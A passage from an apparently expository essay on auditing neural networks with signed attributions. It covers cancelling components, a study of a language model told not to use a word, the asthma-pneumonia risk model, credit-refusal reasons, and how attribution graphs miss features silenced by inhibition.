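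Researchers could also test CPR and CMD on models with a known mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit for the task with two names, then checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, worse than random scores at 0.44, even though it had the best CMD on GPT-2 small for the same task. If such a model contained opposing edges of known strength, researchers could count how many supporting and opposing edges each method found and see whether CPR or CMD agreed better with the count.

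The most direct test of the negative name movers would use prompts on which copying is a mistake. If their function is to suppress copying, a circuit without them should repeat an earlier word with too much confidence where the full model does not. A circuit with them should avoid this error, even if both circuits were equally far from the full model on the original task.

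## What an audit should record, and what it cannot see

Other people need to be able to check an auditor's findings, whether the auditor works for a regulator, a hospital or the company that built the model. A list of unsigned importance scores isn't enough for this, because it omits direction, cancellation and compensation. The table lists seven steps that cover these, along with the mistake each step guards against and the step's main drawback.

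| Step | Guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the question, the readout and the comparison | Answering a different question from the reader's | No computation, but the findings hold only for that question |
| Search by size of effect | Missing parts that oppose the answer or change direction between prompts | Two runs and a backward pass per pair of prompts |
| Report each effect with a sign and an interval | Mistaking opposition for support, or noise for either | One run per part and prompt |
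| Give the supporting total, the opposing total and the net | Overlooking strong parts that cancel | None, once the signed contributions are known |
| Remove the supporters, the opponents, and both | Overlooking parts that react to each other | Three runs per prompt |
| Repeat on other tasks | Calling a useful part a fault | The measurements again for every task |
| Check whether each input is related to the outcome | Mistaking a correction for evidence | No runs, but data with known outcomes |

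The last check suits models with named inputs, such as a patient's age or an applicant's income. Removing groups of parts requires access to the model's internals.

### Carrying out the steps

An auditor should record which inputs they tested, what replaced each removed part, and what a plus or minus sign means. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) shows why the sign needs a definition. It maps 52,116 connections between internal features of a model of single cells, and calls 80.1% of them inhibitory because removing the source feature reduced the activity of the target. Under the usual definition, removing an inhibitor raises the activity of its target, so these connections would count as excitatory. An auditor can avoid this confusion by writing the measured effect, for example "removing this head lowered the readout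 by 0.3".

When the model is almost certain of its answer, changes in probability can make the effect of inhibitory components look trivial. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that sorts neurons into groups and labels them automatically. In one example, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%, and removing a group of inhibitory neurons raised this to 98.4%. The gain is less than two percentage points, but the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rose by 0.80. The same rise in log-odds would increase a probability of 50% to 69%.

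Suppose a search by size yields a shortlist of 30 heads, and the auditor removes each one on 200 prompts. This takes 6,000 runs, plus 200 of the intact model. The prompts should be different from those used in the search, because heads that stand out in one sample do so partly by chance. Even if none of the 30 heads had any effect, the 95% intervals for one or two of them would exclude zero on average, making their effects look positive or negative. The auditor should therefore use a higher confidence level when the shortlist is long. The auditor should also report the share of prompts on which each head's effect was positive, since positive and negative effects can cancel in the average.

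Removing the supporters alone, the opponents alone, and both groups together on 500 prompts takes another 1,500 runs. The other tasks should include a broad sample of ordinary inputs, scored by the loss, because a part that harms one task may prevent serious errors on others.

Researchers have tested only some of these steps. In Wang's small models and artificial tasks, writers and cancellers kept their signs on new prompts, and removing them separately revealed opposition that removing them together had hidden. Pruning experiments support the search by size, and measurements of copy suppression on web text support testing beyond one task. Benchmarks with known answers show that checking for association detects suppressors in linear data, but the check also rejects inputs that matter only in combination.

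Naming the question and reporting both totals are reasonable steps, but the argument for them is arithmetical and they are untested. A test would have to compare auditors' decisions with and without this information. The seven steps also come from separate studies, so it is unknown how well they work together.

### A model told not to use a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells*, Shailesh Rana's study of forbidden words, provides a test case for the procedure. Rana gave 2,500 prompts to the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt has one natural one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___", and comes in a plain version and a version that forbids this answer. The pressure toward a word is the model's probability of giving it under the plain version.

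Rana drew 16 random answers to each forbidding prompt, 40,000 in total. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of them when the pressure was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted probability of using the word is

1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × pressure)),

which rises from 5% at a pressure of 0 to 45% at a pressure of 1. The 95% interval for the slope of 2.76 runs from 2.53 to 3.01.

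An earlier version of the study calculated such intervals as if all 40,000 answers were independent. The revised version resamples whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If all 16 answers to each prompt always agreed, the 40,000 answers would hold no more information than 2,500 independent ones, and the true standard error would be four times the one calculated by assuming independence.

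For the internal analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the answer built from the model's most probable tokens contained the forbidden word. Of the 903 prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, 438 were failures. The table gives the average direct contributions of the last layer (27) to the forbidden word's logit on these prompts. The last three columns can be calculated from the first two.

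| Outcome | Feed-forward block | Attention | Net | Sum of absolute values | Cancellation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word avoided | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 | 10.84 | 22% |
| Word used | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 | 13.21 | 12% |

The direct contribution of attention opposes the forbidden word, so weakening attention would remove some of that opposition. An unsigned report would give the same sizes without the minus signs, so a reader could mistake attention for a minor source of the word and conclude that weakening it would help the model obey.

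When signs are kept, the feed-forward block accounts for most of the difference between obeying and disobeying, though attention appears to when they are dropped. The net contribution is 3.17 higher in the failures, and 2.77 of that comes from the feed-forward block. Under the plain version of the prompts, the contributions were nearly the same for both outcomes, so the gap appears only with the instruction. Attention may still cause part of the feed-forward gap indirectly, which direct contributions don't measure.

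The layer's net effect on the forbidden word's logit is positive even when the model avoids the word, so the balance within this layer alone doesn't determine the outcome. The forbidden word's logit doesn't show whether the layer raised a permitted word even more, so an audit should subtract the strongest competitor's logit from it.

Rana also ran the forbidding prompts on 125 successes and 125 failures, replacing part of the model's internal state with its value from the plain version. Each run replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the position where the answer begins. The table gives the range of average changes in the probability of the forbidden word.

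| Stream replaced after | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| Layers 20–23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| Layers 26–27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Undoing the instruction in the late layers makes the forbidden word more likely in the successes and less likely in the failures. Absolute values would hide this difference in sign and make the late layers look important for both outcomes. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the average by more than 0.10, so no single attention output at this position accounts for the whole effect.

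Replacing the stream at layer 27 must reproduce the plain version's prediction, because only the output step follows that layer. The change of +0.38 there is therefore the instruction's total effect on those prompts with the sign reversed. The earlier layers are more informative because they show where the effect builds up.

The negative sign for failures also depends on which prompts were in the test. Rana divided the test prompts equally among five levels of pressure, so only about a fifth of the failures in the test had a pressure of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of failures in the full set. Among the test failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.19 at that level but raised it by 0.41 at the lowest level. A sample with the same mix of pressure levels as the full set might have given a positive average, so an audit should report results for each level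 separately.

Rana compared failures with successes and found that relative attention to the forbidden word did not distinguish them. The model attended more to that word in the instruction than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The failures alone would have suggested that naming the word backfired. A better indicator was whether the instruction had raised the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

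The study omits two of the audit's steps. It does not remove the supporting and opposing parts as groups or test them on other tasks. It also covers only one model.

Keeping a word out of the answer does not remove it from the model's internal state. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on internal activations detected forbidden concepts with an average AUROC of 0.86. Detection was easier on prompts that forbade a concept than on matched prompts without it. This is partly expected when the prompt names the concept, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

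### When the direction is the finding

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one of the methods learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that had lowered their death rate.

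The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the same rule and could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained.

Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients. Their model adds up 46 curves, one for each input, and ten terms for pairs of inputs. It predicted deaths slightly better than logistic regression (AUROC 0.858 versus 0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Because the model is a sum, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

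A ranking by size could have hidden the problem, because doctors expect asthma to matter in pneumonia and would see nothing odd in a high score. Checking for association would not have caught it either, because asthma was associated with survival. The problem showed up in the minus sign, which people could explain because they knew about hospital practice.

Whether the sign is an error depends on the question the model is used to answer. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it is used for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how likely patients are to die given the care they usually receive, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without that care.

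Direction also matters when a lender has to explain a refusal. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that denies credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or notice of the right to receive them. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, listing the key factors that hurt the applicant's credit score does not satisfy this requirement.

A reason for a refusal has to be something that counted against the applicant. Suppose that, compared with someone who just qualifies, an applicant gains 30 points for income and 5 for time in the job, and loses 40 for card debt and 15 for missed payments. The total is −20, so the lender refuses. An unsigned ranking puts card debt and income first, but income helped the applicant. When signs are included, the two main reasons are card debt and missed payments. The rules do not prescribe signed attributions, but a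 lender that picks reasons from an unsigned ranking can give a false reason. A negative contribution may also be a correction to another input, so the lender still has to check what it means.

### Negative edges in attribution graphs

So far, the audit has covered only active parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that makes it easier to see what this leaves out. The method uses a trained substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks. The substitute is made of units called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, and only about a hundred features are active at each token.

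For one prompt, they draw an attribution graph that links the tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges are signed, and a feature's total input is the sum of the edges that lead to it. The feature is active only if this input exceeds a threshold.

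Complete graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each one by the total for all edges into the same target, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. Multiply the shares along each path to the output, and add up the paths from each feature to get its influence.
4. Keep the features that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

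If A is now the matrix of shares, the third step uses

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where *I* is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths with one more edge.

If a target has incoming edges of +3.0, −2.8 and +0.2, their shares of the total absolute weight are 50%, 47% and 3%. A strong inhibitory edge can therefore survive pruning. But when a feature's influence is calculated from these shares, two paths with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling, so a report should go back to the signed edges.

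Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by removing features on 20 prompts and measuring how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between influence and the absolute value of the effect was 0.72. They used absolute values because influence is unsigned, so the check supports the scores as a measure of how large an effect is but does not test its direction.

### Features that inhibition has silenced

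No pruning rule can keep an inhibitory edge that silences a feature completely, because the graph leaves out inactive features. Suppose the prompt adds 5 to a feature's input, another feature subtracts 6, and the threshold is 0. The total input is −1, so the feature's activity is 0, and so is every edge that leads from it. The graph omits both the feature and the edge of −6 that silenced it. It would also omit a feature that was irrelevant to the prompt, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the graph.

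Ablating the silent feature doesn't reveal it either, because its activity is already zero. Removing the inhibitor would raise the silent feature's input to 5 and activate it. Removing an inhibitor can therefore change the output a lot, even though the graph shows no path that explains the change.

Anthropic researchers found that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks something. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, these features promote the reply that the model cannot find a record of such a person. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". A graph of only the active features would show what promotes "Basketball" but not why the model didn't decline to answer.

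To test the explanation, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. The evidence is incomplete because such experiments needed much stronger activations than normal, and because activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

An auditor who wants to know why a model invents facts may need to see this kind of inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs omit it by default. They can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, but their largest substitute for this model has 30 million features to choose from. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking for features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works only if the auditor can think of a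 suitable comparison.

Another suggestion is to search for features that would become active after a single ablation. Studying connections across many prompts does not automatically solve the problem, because researchers need to discard meaningless connections and may do so by keeping only those between features that are often active together. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so this filter would delete the connection.

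The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes direct effects only for features with non-zero activity, so an auditor who relies on its graphs will miss inactive features. The library also lets users set features to any value, so an auditor who has a candidate inactive feature can test it.

The graphs also hold the model's attention weights fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. They would miss the main effect of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads. Anthropic researchers have since developed a way to break down attention as well.

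### Recovering silent features

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies attribution graphs to image-generating models and explains a feature's input instead of its activity. In the example above, this makes the contributions of +5 and −6 visible even though the activity is zero. The auditor still has to choose which feature to explain, and each graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one high-end processor.

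In the graph of a cat feature, they found a feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they generated 36 images from prompts about dogs under each of three interventions:

| Intervention | Images that showed a cat |
|---|---|
| Reverse the suspected suppressor | 0 of 36 |
| Suppress the dog features | 1 of 36 |
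| Do both, at lower strengths | 13 of 36 |

Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of the 36 images but almost never produced a cat. Testing the suppressor alone would have suggested that it does nothing, so this case also supports removing parts together. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because both the strengths and the combination of features differed. They also warn that summing a feature's edges over all positions in an image can hide cancellation between positions.

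Other work aims to find silent features without choosing one in advance. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) scores features in five language models by how strongly the input drives them, how strongly active features inhibit them, and how much the behaviour under study depends on them.
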